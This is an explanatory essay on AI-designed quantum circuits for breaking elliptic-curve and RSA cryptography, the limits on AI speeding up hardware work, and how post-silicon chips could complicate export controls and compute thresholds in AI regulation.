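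The demanding step in the elliptic-curve calculation is modular inversion, the counterpart of division in the arithmetic that the code uses. The calculation branches many times, and a quantum circuit must be able to run backwards, so earlier designs stored a record of every branch in extra qubits. After 53 hours, Claude found a formula that recovers the branches from the numbers themselves. One of the resulting circuits uses 12% more qubits than the smallest earlier design but a seventeenth as many gates. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that other earlier designs had already reduced the number of gates by using many more qubits, so the circuit is not 17 times better than every earlier design.

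Some of the savings come from accepting rare failures. In another decoder, Claude cut a worst-case reserve of 665 qubits to 19. *Claude Mythos 5 самостоятельно разработал квантовые схемы* (2026) reports that in 403 million simulations the smaller reserve ran out about once in 10,000 cases, a failure rate the algorithm can tolerate.

*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* describes circuits whose compressed registers overflow about once in ten billion cases. Random tests can't reveal failures that rare, so the paper's team calculated upper limits on the error. Most of the gates the model saved came from sharing each table lookup among up to 24 primes, where Gidney's circuit looked up each prime separately. The first circuit to get below a billion gates needs 2,433 logical qubits, about 1.7 times as many as Gidney's, which offsets part of the saving. Measured by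 qubits times gates, the gain is 70%.

Lahiri and Marquardt (2026), in *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, used a language model to find small circuits for preparing and manipulating logical qubits, and checked each one against an exhaustive list of faults. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), another team reported that it had already improved on Gu and colleagues' results on all three benchmarks they shared, so the easy gains are evidently not used up.

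An improvement in the score may not bring a proportional benefit on a physical machine. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) notes that with high-rate codes, idle logical qubits require fewer resources than active ones, while the score counts them equally. A circuit that saves only idle qubits would therefore help a machine with such codes less than the score suggests.

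Competition can also produce rapid progress. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people cut the same kind of score for elliptic-curve point addition by 86% in about two months. Eli Ben-Sasson, who runs the cryptography company StarkWare, told the outlet that halving the resources needed for an attack means every forecast of its date needs to move earlier.

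It does bring the date closer, but by less than his remark suggests. By Proctor and colleagues' measure, the largest circuits that machines can run have been doubling in size every 1.4 to 2.1 years. If that rate holds, halving the necessary size saves one doubling, or about one to two years, and a sixfold cut saves roughly four to five years. Those savings matter for cryptography but don't change the outlook for running AI models, because even a 9,100-fold saving is tiny next to the 10¹³-fold disadvantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

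### What AI can't hurry

AI is also helping engineers run quantum hardware. The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) describes a neural-network decoder that ran thousands of times faster than existing versions, with error rates up to 17 times lower. In August, QuEra (2026) announced that Claude had written and tested a control program for one of its laser systems. The program restores the laser in seconds after a disturbance, while an expert needs minutes. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* reports that the tests covered hundreds of simulated and real disturbances. Such automation could save a lot of time on a machine that has to run for days.

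Circuit design suits AI unusually well because an ordinary computer can check each attempt quickly. But new devices are slower to test because engineers have to build them, and the MoS₂ processor took about 130 batches even though it has only 120 transistors.

Suppose a chip project needs ten rounds, each with one month of design and three months in the factory, for a total of 40 months. If AI made the design instant, the project would still take 30 months. AI could save more time by predicting which experiments will fail, since a team that needs five rounds instead of ten finishes in half the time. But better predictions require data, and for a new material somebody has to measure those data first.

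### Which AI forecasts need new hardware?

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: it could improve the algorithms and data used for AI (the software loop), design better chips (the chip-technology loop), and help build more chips (the chip-production loop). They expect the software loop to start first, because new code can go into use much sooner than new chips or factories.

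The software loop runs on chips that companies already own, so forecasts based on it don't depend on a successor to silicon. Researchers disagree about how far the loop could go without more computing power, because new algorithms have to be tested in experiments that use many chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, hardware would matter, but more GPUs would work just as well as a new kind of hardware.

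The chip-production loop doesn't need a new substrate at first either. The power of the largest data centre is growing about 2.3-fold a year, and because chips also become 40% more efficient each year, its computing power is growing about 3.2-fold. If efficiency stopped improving, computing power could still grow 2.3-fold a year as long as companies could find the money and electricity. That couldn't last long, because at that rate, starting from one gigawatt, the largest data centre would need about 4,000 gigawatts after ten years, more than the world's average electricity output today. So forecasts for the next few years depend mainly on spending, while forecasts of steady growth through the 2030s depend much more on efficiency.

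Only the chip-technology loop could need a new substrate. Any forecast of much more than the roughly 120-fold improvement left in conventional silicon assumes that reversible logic or some other successor will work. If AI made chip progress five times as fast, that improvement would be exhausted in under three years. The forecast would then depend on getting a new technology from laboratory to factory far faster than the 23 years that fin-shaped transistors took.

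Whether pessimistic forecasts hold can also depend on new hardware. Dettmers's argument that AI will stall is mainly about moving data, so an optical multiplier would do little to prove him wrong, but a chip that stores the whole model where it does the arithmetic might.

### Rules that count chips and FLOPs

Governments use computing power to decide which AI models and chips to regulate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are easy to detect, governments can deny people access to chips, regulators can measure how much computing a chip provides or a training run uses, and a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. A successor to silicon could weaken each of these advantages.

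This hardware would first make computing power harder to measure. The US export rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its peak multiply-and-add operations, in trillions a second, by two and by the number of bits in each number. The main limit is 4,800, and Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000. Lightmatter's photonic processor, which does 65.5 trillion multiplications a second, would score about 2,100 if regulators counted its numbers as 16-bit and about 1,050 if they counted them as 8-bit, which may be closer to the precision of its optical signals. Extropic's p-bits draw samples instead of multiplying numbers, so it isn't clear what score they should get.

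A second test in the same rules divides the score by the chip's area, to catch designs that pack high performance into a small area. It counts only the area built with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern factories. A chip built entirely from flat transistors, as today's MoS₂ processors are, would have no area to divide by.

Laws about AI models usually set thresholds by the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. These rules would work for a photonic processor that does the same matrix multiplications as a GPU, because a company can count the operations from the design of its network. But a reversible chip runs each program forwards and then backwards, so a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs would become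 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the European threshold, although the finished model would be identical. It is similarly unclear how to count the operations in Microsoft's optical loop, which repeats its calculation until the signals settle.

Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use such limits as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A filter that can't measure computation on a new kind of machine would miss some of them. The EU has a partial remedy, because the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

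New kinds of chip could also weaken export controls. The United States and its allies can restrict the most advanced silicon because making it requires EUV machines, which only ASML sells. Lightmatter's control chips use a 12-nanometre process that doesn't need EUV, and the efficiency projected for the nanotube tensor processor assumes features of 180 nanometres, which many more factories can make. Chinese groups built that processor and several of the leading MoS₂ machines. If one of these technologies became competitive, controls on EUV would be less effective, and governments would have to look for new bottlenecks, such as the equipment for growing the crystals. Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which the United States tightened in December 2024, would still affect photonic processors that load their weights from outside, but would do less to restrict analog chips that store the weights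 themselves.

Computing clusters would be harder to detect if the new chips used much less power. A cluster that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide. With chips a hundred times as efficient, the same computing would take one megawatt, no more than a large office building uses.

Since September 2024, the United States has had export rules specifically for quantum computers, based on the number of physical qubits and the error rate of two-qubit gates. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is covered only if its gates fail at most once in 10,000 operations, and one with 100 to 199 only if they fail at most once in 1,000. A machine with 2,000 or more is covered at any error rate. These limits don't account for how the qubits are connected, which largely determines how many logical qubits a machine can hold. They also have little to do with AI, since a machine well above them would still be poor at training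 a model.
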